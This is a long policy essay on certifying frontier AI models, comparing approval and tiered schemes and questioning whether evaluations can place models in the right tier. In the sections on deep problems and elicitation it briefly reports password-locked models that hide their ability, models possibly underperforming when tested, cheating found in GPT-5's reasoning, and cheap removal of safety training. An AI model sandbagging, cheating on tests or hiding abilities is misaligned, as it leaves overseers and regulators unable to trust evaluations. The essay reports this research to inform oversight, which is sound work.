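For AI, *Certified Safe* suggests requiring a low rate of harmful answers on BBQ, a set of questions that checks whether a model relies on social stereotypes. As with the climb rule, a developer can run the test and the agency can set the limit. However, nobody can work out from a BBQ score how many job applicants a model will treat unfairly, while an engineer can use a climb gradient to tell whether an aeroplane will clear a hill.

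The difference is greater where somebody is trying to make the model fail. An aeroplane faces the same physics in service as it did in the test, but people attacking a model look for requests its testers left out. Suppose the agency requires Heron, with its safeguards on, to give useful help with fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests about making a known pathogen. If Heron refused 3,000 such requests in a row, chosen at random from a large collection, Larkfield could say with 95 percent confidence that Heron met the standard, but only for requests like those in the collection.

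Together, the requirements must cover every danger, though no single one has to. *Certified Safe* recommends threat modelling, which means listing the ways a system could cause harm and writing a requirement for each. Aviation rules already reflect similar thinking, such as the requirement that a flight attendant have an emergency way into the cockpit in case both pilots pass out. Aviation regulators had decades of accidents to learn from, but an AI agency would have to imagine many of the dangers. *Certified Safe* suggests public comments and commissioned studies to help find them.

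The paper also warns that very specific requirements can give an illusion of safety, and that an early certification basis may have to rely more on broad principles. This is sensible, but it weakens the comparison with the FAA. A principle such as "the model must not significantly help a novice to make a weapon" covers far more than a test score does, but again requires someone to decide what counts as significant.

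### Testing, release and service

Once the agency has accepted the certification basis, the certification plan and the final version of Heron, Larkfield runs the planned experiments. It must try to bring out Heron's worst behaviour with every technique users would have. If Larkfield wanted to publish the weights, for example, its testers would have to try retraining the model to remove its safeguards. The company sends in results as they arrive so that the agency can start checking early.

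A broad principle needs an argument as well as test results. *Certified Safe* suggests laying out the argument in goal structuring notation, a kind of diagram engineers use for submarines and railways. The main claim goes at the top and branches into smaller claims, each with evidence beneath it. An inspector can then see which claim would fail if a test turned out to be wrong.

The agency has full access to Heron, including its weights. It repeats a sample of Larkfield's experiments, preferably without telling the company which ones, and over the years it builds up its own private tests. If the board cannot confirm that Heron meets a requirement, it can ask for more evidence. If it concludes that Heron does not meet it, Larkfield can change the model or the planned release. Changing the model means repeating a large share of the tests.

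Suppose Heron gives useful help with 1 in 200 of the dangerous requests, five times the limit. Larkfield then offers it only to research institutions it has vetted, instead of retraining it. Under *Certified Safe*, this can exempt Heron from the requirement it failed. The decision is reasonable because fewer dangerous people will be able to use the model. But a thief could do just as much harm with the weights, so security matters as much as it would have for a public release.

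The agency then issues the deployment card, which specifies who may use Heron and how. Any other use is illegal. The card can also require outside monitoring, an emergency shutdown procedure and security at the sites that run the model. The card comes with instructions for continued safety, modelled on the FAA's instructions for continued airworthiness. Larkfield must periodically retest Heron with the latest techniques, report harmful incidents and near misses, and admit inspectors.

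The certificate has no expiry date. If Larkfield wants to fine-tune Heron to fix a safety problem, it notifies the agency and may have to repeat some tests, but Heron normally stays in service in the meantime. If an inspection goes badly, the agency can fine Larkfield or suspend or revoke the certificate.

### Five deep problems

*Certified Safe* discusses 13 difficulties with its own plan. It calls three of them shallow, meaning that known methods can solve them, and four "blurry", because there is too little evidence to judge. It leaves one ungraded, the question of whether another kind of regulation would work better. The remaining five are deep problems, which could defeat the scheme without much more research:

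- Companies might use or release a model that the agency has not certified.
- The agency might be unable to write a list of requirements that covers every serious danger.
- Developers might lack experiments reliable enough to show that a model meets those requirements.
- A compute threshold might let dangerous models through.
- The process might slow American developers too much.

Secret use inside the company is the hardest kind of cheating to detect. Larkfield could copy Heron on the day training ended and give it to its own engineers. It could also have one model certified and release another. Researchers have already built "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model until the user enters a password. Volkswagen did something similar when it fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators found out when an employee ignored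 instructions and told them. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers.

It also argues that most companies would behave well because they would soon need approval for their next model. Boeing seldom needs approval for an entirely new design, which may help explain the risks it took with the 737 MAX. The incentive to behave well is an advantage of regulating a fast-moving industry, but it is weakest when a company believes its current model will put it permanently ahead.

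The two problems with requirements and experiments concern the contents of the certification basis, so reordering the gates would not solve them. Falling training costs weaken the threshold. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that training a model with the abilities expected at 10^26 operations would cost $1 million by 2028, down from more than $150 million in 2024.

On delay, *Certified Safe* points out that regulators get faster with practice. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Eleven months would still be far too long for AI, where, according to the paper, no company's lead lasts more than a year. The scheme assumed that each developer would release a new generation of models every year or two, but developers now replace their models within months.

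One problem graded shallow now looks deeper. *Certified Safe* predicted that the agency would handle few applications at a time, because no model was known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations as of August 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* later forecast about 24 models above that threshold by the end of 2026. With that many, the agency would need many more experts than *Certified Safe* predicted, or a higher threshold.

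### The comparison with medicines

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, asked whether approval regulation suits frontier AI. Using medicines as their example, they listed the conditions that make drug approval work. The regulator can identify the product and its maker, see which tests the maker runs, and measure most of the likely harms, and there are few enough companies for officials to keep track of. Carpenter and Ezell doubted that frontier AI met these conditions yet but thought it might in future. *Certified Safe* cites their paper and answers some of its objections.

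The procedure deals best with risks that arise before release. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but a thief can copy an unreleased model and run it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore asked whether developers should need approval for large training runs or for the data centres that host them. *Certified Safe* requires approval for both. Its checkpoints also let the agency act while a dangerous ability is still developing. Developers could still secretly use a model internally, and the most capable states could still steal one.

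An AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug is. A drug is a particular molecule, so every patient who takes it takes the same thing. A developer can fine-tune an AI model, a customer can connect it to new tools, and anyone with the weights can retrain it. Regulators then have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. They also have trouble combining evidence, because two reports of harm may concern versions that behave differently.

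*Certified Safe* ties the certificate to one model in one setting and requires new tests after significant changes. That works reasonably well for a model that stays on its developer's computers, but not for one whose weights are published, because the developer can't notify the agency about changes that strangers make. Fine-tuning the model in tests before release reveals some of what those strangers could do, but only with the methods available at the time. The paper also doesn't say how large a change must be before the agency should treat the result as a new model.

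The objection about uncertainty remains largely unanswered. The economist Frank Knight distinguished ordinary risk from uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but cannot put probabilities on them. Drug regulators usually deal with ordinary risk. They know that many medicines can damage the liver, how to measure the damage and roughly how often to expect it. Carpenter and Ezell argued that AI may involve Knight's kind of uncertainty and also something worse, in which people cannot even list the events. Regulators may then assume that the worst harm so far is the worst that can happen. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators' stress tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

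*Certified Safe* has a partial reply for dangers that people can name. Without calculating a probability, an agency can require a developer to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, provided the risk also seems below an unacceptable level. The board would have to use its judgement, much as Anthropic's executives do, but its members would not work for the company. A list of requirements offers no protection against dangers that nobody has thought of, and *Certified Safe* acknowledges this by grading the problem deep.

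Carpenter and Ezell also showed how easily duties after approval can lapse. They cite a study of drugs approved by the FDA in 2008, which found that after five years the makers had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies and submitted another 8 for review. Larkfield's periodic tests of Heron would depend on the same kind of promise. An agency could do better by suspending certificates automatically when a company misses a test, but *Certified Safe* leaves suspension to the agency's discretion.

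### Legal limits and a gradual start

American courts might object to the procedure. Mark and Scher (2025) concluded in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a new law to create it. They thought the First Amendment probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if a court treated releasing a model as speech, a licensing scheme could survive if it set clear standards, made decisions promptly, let applicants go to court and required the government to justify any refusal.

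*Certified Safe* fits the last of these conditions badly, because it makes the developer prove that a model is safe. A certification basis full of broad principles might also not count as a clear standard. But Mark and Scher expected slow rulemaking to be the bigger obstacle. The FAA's rule on classifying failures was out of date for more than 20 years, and an AI agency that needed even one year to change a requirement would be testing new models against an outdated set of dangers.

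A government could adopt the five phases gradually. *Certified Safe* says an agency could begin by approving releases and add approval for training later, when theft becomes a greater danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) starts with training instead. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each one, and perhaps eventually need permission to begin.

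The history of drug regulation gives some support for starting gradually. The first federal drug law, in 1906, let officials remove products from the market but not review most of them before sale, and the FDA's present system took most of a century to develop. Carpenter and Ezell thought regulators could likewise learn what to measure by starting with lighter AI rules. They also thought it dangerous to wait for those lessons, because society might not recover from the worst accidents.

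## 2024 to 2026: schemes that sort models into several tiers

*Certified Safe* uses one threshold, and every model above it must pass the same checks. Other proposals since 2024 use several tiers, with light duties for systems just above the lowest threshold and the heaviest duties for only a few. Tutt proposed a scale of five types in 2017, and the leading developers already sort their own models. Some of the newer schemes rate what a system can do, while others rate how much control a person keeps over it.

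### Tiers that decide what needs permission

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, published a complete draft bill for Congress, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill, announced in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would create a federal agency to sort AI systems by level of concern. Mowshowitz went through the text section by section in *RTFB*.

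A low-concern system has no ability likely to pose a major security risk. A medium-concern system has a small chance of acquiring one, for example if it turns out somewhat more powerful than expected. A high-concern system already has at least one, or has abilities at or very near the frontier. The agency would start by using training compute as a proxy. A system trained with fewer than 10^24 operations would count as low concern, and one trained with 10^24 or more as medium concern, unless it qualifies for a higher tier. That threshold is a hundredth of the one in President Biden's executive order. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run of that size costs about $700,000, so the bill could apply to quite small companies. Mowshowitz thought the threshold was too low.

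The developer of a medium-concern system would register its training plan in advance, including the location, purpose and maximum compute, and then test the model every month. If the model scored 80 percent on any of certain benchmarks, the system would become high-concern, so the developer would have to stop training and report it.

A high-concern system would need four permits, one each for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. A deployment permit would cover one version of the model and one set of users, and the company would have to reapply if it substantially changed either. A randomly selected panel of three judges would rule on each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. The company could appeal to a board and then to the courts.

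The judges would score applications on factors such as the company's reputation and its demonstrated ability to forecast what its models can do, which *Certified Safe* later rewarded too. Mowshowitz worried that officials could use such a loose standard to shut out newcomers or companies they disliked. A score with no fixed pass mark also does not easily meet Mark and Scher's condition that a licensing scheme set clear standards. A fixed checklist has the opposite weakness, because a careless developer can satisfy every item and still build something dangerous. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the whole bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint".

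A fast track, with a form of less than two pages, would cover specialised products such as tools for weather forecasting, fraud detection and image generation. The bill otherwise rates models by their abilities, but eligibility for the fast track would depend on their use. Mowshowitz thought it should depend on abilities. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, pointed out that a powerful model built for a narrow task could pick up broad abilities. For instance, a model that predicts supply and demand does best if it can forecast events all over the world.

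A class of extremely high concern sits above these tiers. The agency would have 12 months from the bill's passage to define it and 30 months to write the conditions for deployment. It would have to consider whether a mathematical proof shows that the system will keep to its intended goals, and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz expected no system in that class to meet such conditions for now, which would in practice ban their deployment. A revised bill, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), kept the permits but based them on independent private audits.

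In 2025, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a different set of tiers, based on how many of three traits a system has in strong form. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. An earlier table from the institute (Future of Life Institute, 2023) used the names of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and defined them by potential harm, with 10^26 operations as a trigger for ASL-3.

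A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long or complex tasks in the real world with little supervision, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it has a wide range of uses, including tasks its developer never trained it for. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must match them across a broad range of tasks. Aguirre classes GPT-4 as strong only in generality, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as strong in intelligence but not generality.

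| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three traits | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, with controls such as a non-removable kill switch |
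| RT-4 | More than 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 a second in use | Banned | Banned |

The ban on RT-4 would last until countries agreed to lift it. The speed limit is generous, since a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have to generate more than 120 million tokens a second to reach it. Aguirre's count of training compute is stricter than the ones in law because it includes the compute used to train any larger model whose answers the developer used as data. This would close the gap that the California and New York statutes leave for distilled models.

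Counting traits puts some systems in surprising tiers. MuZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and video games, is strong in both generality and intelligence by Aguirre's examples, so it falls in RT-2 and needs independent audits. An AI system with an expert's knowledge of viruses and no other skill would be strong only in intelligence and would fall in RT-1. Aguirre suggested that such a system should probably go in a higher tier, but that requires a judgement about biology, which the scheme was designed to avoid.

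Aguirre expected regulation to take years and wanted liability to come first. Makers of systems with all three traits would face strict liability, while those whose systems lacked at least one could argue for ordinary fault-based liability. Scherer's 2016 plan similarly offered developers lighter liability if their systems were certified.

### Levels based on the person's role

Engineers have long had scales for how much control a person keeps over a machine. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own AI agents, traces them to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best-known descendant is the set of levels for self-driving cars.

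*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies the idea to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Its five levels are named after the user's role. At L1 the user is an operator who directs every action. At L2 the user and agent are collaborators who plan and act together. At L3 the agent leads and consults the user for expertise and preferences. At L4 the user is an approver, and the agent involves them only when a specified risk requires their approval. At L5 the user can only observe. Feng and colleagues suggest that autonomy certificates could be based on these levels and govern how agents behave alone and in groups. ARC has adopted the levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

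Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities and the environment it works in. The same model could be an L2 agent in one product and an L5 agent in another. Aguirre would count both as strongly autonomous if a user could easily turn one into the other. The disagreement matters most for a capable model with a removable approval step. A certificate limiting it to L4 would mean little if a customer could delete the line of code that asks for approval. But under Aguirre's rule, a developer who has built a reliable approval step gets no credit for it until it is hard to remove.

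The aviation regulator EASA (2026) similarly sorts AI used in aircraft, air traffic control and other aviation work into four levels, based on the relationship between the system and its human user. A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or affecting a decision. A Level 1 system assists a person. A Level 2 system can decide and act automatically while a person oversees it, and a Level 3 system can operate in real time with little or no human intervention. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's latest draft guidance, Level 3 is divided into 3A, where a person stands by to step in when alerted, and 3B, where no person takes part.

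The evidence an applicant must supply also depends on an assurance level, which EASA would assign to each AI system, as with ordinary aviation software, based on the damage its failure could do. An AI that recommends a seat-cleaning schedule and one that helps to steer could both be Level 1 or both be Level 2, but the second would need far more testing. mefby also describes a proposal that could lower the required assurance by one level for AI that makes flying safer overall, though never where a failure could be catastrophic.

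Most of this is still draft guidance. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the rules cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and that a second proposal will adapt them to each branch of aviation. The guidance on Level 3 came later, in a concept paper that EASA (2026) opened for comment in June. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, as saying that the agency is already working on several certification projects, including updates to the special conditions for large aeroplanes and an AI system for detecting traffic.

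EASA always starts from an intended function. An applicant must state what the system is for and the conditions in which it will work, and provide evidence that covers those conditions. The draft guidance reportedly allows large language models under strict limits, but it places artificial general intelligence outside "what can presently be certified". The aviation levels are therefore good evidence that a regulator can classify AI built into a particular product, but much weaker evidence that it can classify a frontier model before anyone knows its uses.

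### Tiers that limit who may use a model

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, separate the question of who may use a system from the question of how capable it may become. Most schemes combine the two. MAIAM's tiers govern who may use a system. Tier 1 systems are intended for learning. Anyone could use them anonymously, and developers could publish their weights. Tier 2 systems are for research and development, and checks on their users tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 covers systems at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations could use them, the provider would log every use, and nobody could download the weights.

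Four measures decide the tier: capability, autonomy, the field in which the system works, and a combined measure of its declared purpose and demonstrated safety. The highest result wins:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety)

A modest model that helps run a power grid is in Tier 3 because of where it is used. A declared purpose can raise the tier but never lower it, so a developer cannot get a frontier model into Tier 1 by declaring it a teaching aid.

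Toh and Jain's main reason for the restrictions is that outsiders can alter a model after its tests if its weights are published, a problem that *Certified Safe* also faced. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing.

Taken literally, the scheme would remove many systems from public use. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic offers to everyone with strong safeguards, would be in Tier 3 because of its capability, and better safeguards could only widen access within that tier. Any system offered for autonomous operation is also at least Tier 3, which seems to include a small agent that files a person's email overnight. Toh and Jain concede that their restrictions would concentrate capability in fewer hands. They also want a capability ceiling above which nobody should build a system, but they give no number for it.

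The five schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | What it rates | Measure | Tiers | What the top tier forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model bill, 2024 | AI systems, from training onwards | Compute at first, then dangerous abilities and closeness to the frontier | 4 | Deployment, until the system meets conditions the agency has yet to write |
| Aguirre's risk tiers, 2025 | AI systems | Number of strong traits, with compute for the top tier | 5 | Training and release |
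| Autonomy levels, 2025 | AI agents | The user's role | 5 | Nothing in itself |
| Accessibility Model, 2026 | AI systems and access to them | Highest of four measures | 3 | Public weights and use by unvetted people |
| European aviation levels, 2026 | AI systems in aviation | Authority the person keeps | 4 | Nothing in itself |

### One agent in five schemes

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer of Heron, builds a coding agent called Kestrel on a general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Kestrel can find and exploit software flaws as well as a specialist can. In biology it is no more useful than a search engine. One customer lets it work alone but requires an engineer's approval before it touches a live system. Another leaves it running overnight while an engineer watches a log but has no part in its decisions.

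| Scheme | With an engineer's approval | Alone overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Model bill | High concern | High concern |
| Aguirre's risk tiers | RT-2 or RT-3 | RT-2 or RT-3 |
| Autonomy levels | L4 | L5 |
| Accessibility Model | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |
| European aviation levels | Level 2 | Level 3 |

Under the model bill, one dangerous ability is enough to put a model in the high tier, so Kestrel's hacking ability would place it there. Larkfield would need all four permits. The second customer's arrangement would not change the tier, but it might require a new permit if the agency considered unsupervised work a feature missing from the original application. The Accessibility Model leads to a similar result for the same reason. Students and hobbyists would lose all access to Kestrel, no matter how limited its biology knowledge was.

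Kestrel's weakness in biology could lower its grade only under Aguirre's scheme, and only indirectly. Kestrel is autonomous and general in both arrangements, but it counts as strongly intelligent only if it matches experts across a broad range of tasks, and regulators could disagree about whether software is broad enough. If it fails this test, it is in RT-2 and Larkfield only has to register before training, whereas if it passes, it is in RT-3 and Larkfield needs approval before training. Neither result indicates how well Kestrel can hack, which is the danger it actually poses.

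The two scales based on the person's role separate the customers but don't measure what Kestrel can do. An agent that could only rename files would also get L5 for working overnight. EASA's levels would apply only if somebody used Kestrel in aviation. If an aircraft maker used it to write flight software, EASA would first ask whether engineers checked the result. A tool may need no approval of its own if people fully and independently verify its output, but if they rely on the output unchecked, the maker must qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk.

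### One overall grade or one for each risk

A regulator who knows only Kestrel's single grade, Tier 3, can't tell whether to worry about computer attacks or pathogens, which call for different safeguards. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological viruses would inconvenience Kestrel's biology users without hindering a hacker.

The main alternative is to grade each risk separately, as OpenAI does and as Anthropic has done since it separated its capability thresholds from its safeguards. A framework published by METR (2025) defines separate tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for loss of control and for harmful manipulation, with safeguards for each tier. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, allows this approach. Signatories use risk tiers with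 safety margins to judge whether the risks they identify are acceptable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Separate grades let a regulator correct a badly drawn biology threshold without changing models' tiers in other fields.

Grading a model by its highest result is cautious, and each added measure makes it more so. If each of the Accessibility Model's four measures had a 5 percent chance of placing a model too high, and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19 percent. Real errors would probably overlap, which would reduce the figure, but a long list of measures would still push harmless models into higher tiers.

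Even so, a single grade has advantages. A customer or a court can understand it easily, and a rule about who may buy a model needs a clear answer. Abilities can also combine in ways that separate grades miss. Kestrel knows little biology, but it might be able to install and run specialised protein-design software, which a biology test made up only of questions would not detect. Autonomy similarly increases almost every other risk, because an agent that works for days without supervision can do more with its abilities. Separate grades work only if evaluators test each risk with the tools a real user would have, and they give no protection against a danger that has no category.

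Theft is the strongest argument for an overall grade. Someone who steals a model's weights gets all its abilities, so a developer can't protect only the dangerous ones. Security therefore has to match the highest grade in any category, while filters and restrictions on users can follow the separate grades. Aircraft certification combines the two approaches, with one type certificate for the airliner and separate levels for its systems. A certificate for Kestrel could likewise list a high grade for hacking and a low one for biology. Larkfield would have to monitor requests to attack computers and secure the weights to the level the hacking grade required, but it could leave most biology questions unrestricted.

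## From 2024: whether tests can place a model in the right tier

A certificate that graded Kestrel high for hacking and low for biology would be only as good as the tests behind it. An evaluator has to get the best performance out of the model, score the results, and judge from the score how much harm somebody could do with the model in the real world. But the model may be capable of more than the evaluator drew out, the scoring may be unreliable, and a good score on written virology questions may be a poor guide to what a novice could do in a laboratory with the model's help.

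### Getting the best performance out of a model

Evaluators call this step elicitation. They can reword the instructions, let the model reason longer, train it further on similar tasks, or put it in a better scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work.

Extra reasoning can change a model's score a great deal. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and varied the models' reasoning effort, which controls how much a model writes to itself before it answers. On the paper's strictest measure of consistency, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3 percent at low effort to 67.6 percent at the highest, and Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from 8.0 percent with no reasoning to 44.7 percent. But Gemini 4 Neon hardly changed, and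 Gemini 4 Carbon gained 42 points in mathematics and symbol manipulation but only 3 in vision. Because the gain varies so much by model and subject, an evaluator can't test a model at low effort and add a standard correction.

Refusals also make a model look less capable than it is. The questions were harmless, but Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6 percent of runs, which lowered its score on the same measure by 4.4 points. Refusals are likely to be much more common on questions about pathogens, so an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do needs a version with its safeguards off.

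The evidence on scaffolds is mixed. According to a comment on the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR tried the commercial coding tools Codex and Claude Code in place of its own scaffolds and found no significant difference. That is reassuring for software tasks, where evaluators have years of practice. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) studied how test formats and scaffolds affect measured safety, and predicts that multiple-choice tests will misstate the real risks in dangerous areas such as biological weapons and hacking. The prediction is based on results for other properties, and Gringras calls testing it in those dangerous areas the highest priority for further work.

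Further training poses a different problem, because much of it happens after the test. Heim and Koessler cited gains from later improvements, which imply that a score from before release is only a minimum. A user with the weights can keep improving the model for years.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, or perform below its ability for some other reason. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used another AI system to review the model's written reasoning for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The method works only while a model's written reasoning reflects fairly accurately how it reached its answer.

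### Scoring the results

Most tests mainly report how often a model is right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues measured how consistently a model is right over repeated tries. They sorted their questions into 136 groups of four closely related questions and ran each question six times. From these runs they calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

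Requiring four correct answers in four tries is a severe standard. If a model gets a question right in five of six runs, its single-try accuracy on that question is 83 percent. But only five of the 15 ways to choose four of those runs leave out the mistake, so its chance of four correct answers is one in three.

| Model | Single try | At least once in 16 tries | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
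| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The scores probably overstate how unreliable the models are at ordinary tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. The gap between the columns still matters for certification, because a single-try average is the wrong measure for both dangerous abilities and safeguards. For a dangerous ability, the regulator should care most about whether the model succeeds at least once. A model that finds a working attack on a computer in 10 percent of tries has a 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent, chance of finding at least one in 20 independent tries, and the hacker will know which one worked. For a safeguard, the regulator should care about whether it works every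 time.

The questions can also be faulty. After checking that people could answer them, Kelly and colleagues audited the remaining 251 groups and threw out 115 for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. The questions covered things like counting and colours. A faulty question about viral genetics would be harder to spot, and few people could check it.

METR's main measure, the time horizon, avoids some of these difficulties by comparing models with people. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons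 on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

This progress makes the measure harder to maintain. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026). Once a model can do nearly all of them, the estimate depends on a handful of long tasks. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For many of the longest tasks, METR had to guess how long a person would take. Better measurements require a lot of specialists' time. Timing two people on each of 50 new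 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

The choice of tasks and the method of analysis can also change a model's measured horizon, even when the model itself stays the same. In January, METR (2026) re-scored existing models on a revised task set with 31 long tasks instead of 14. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models, and some fell by as much as 20 percent.

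*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. The horizons themselves were much less stable. If METR's estimates of human times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short. Forecasters can tolerate that error because they mainly need the trend, but a regulator needs the horizon itself to decide whether a particular model has passed a fixed threshold.

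Some important abilities can't be tested with questions that have checkable answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relayed a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found models improving on hard-to-score tasks, which call for judgement close to what a person needs to run a research project or plan a weapon. Automatic scoring doesn't easily solve the testing problem, because models can cheat, and METR's review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating.

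### From a score to real danger

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on the last step, from a randomized trial in a biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

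The work imitated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants first practised measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus of a type used in gene therapy. A fifth task was to measure RNA. Nobody gave the participants a protocol or told them which materials to use, and the inventory included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

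| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew the cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew the cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The models made no significant difference to completion of the three core tasks, which was the main result, but there were signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group grew its cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

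So the trial's results make a very large effect unlikely, but they can't distinguish no effect from a doubling. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group to finish the core tasks, and far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 250 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. Even if we knew the figure was 1.4, we still couldn't say whether the help was "significant".

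A written test gave a different result. In the planning trial that led Anthropic to activate its ASL-3 protections, people with Claude Opus 4 scored more than twice as high as people with only the internet. Participants in the laboratory trial could use the same model. The two trials tested different people on different tasks, and it is easier to improve a plan than someone's manual skill. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not tell when a model's advice was wrong. For example, models often supplied incorrect DNA sequences for the assembly task. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

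The trial's date limits what it can show about models now on sale. GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended, so participants did most of the work with older models. The paper appeared six months after the last session. Software horizons that double every 3.6 months would more than triple in that time. Biology may not have moved as fast, but a regulator still could not use this result to place a model from December 2026 in a tier. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since newer tools and more practised users could do better. The result could also overstate the risk, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which somebody making a weapon would have to set up first.

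The same problem of inference arises with software. METR's tasks are self-contained so that they are fair to people and models, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire, not an experienced employee, could do in two hours. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's own capabilities index.

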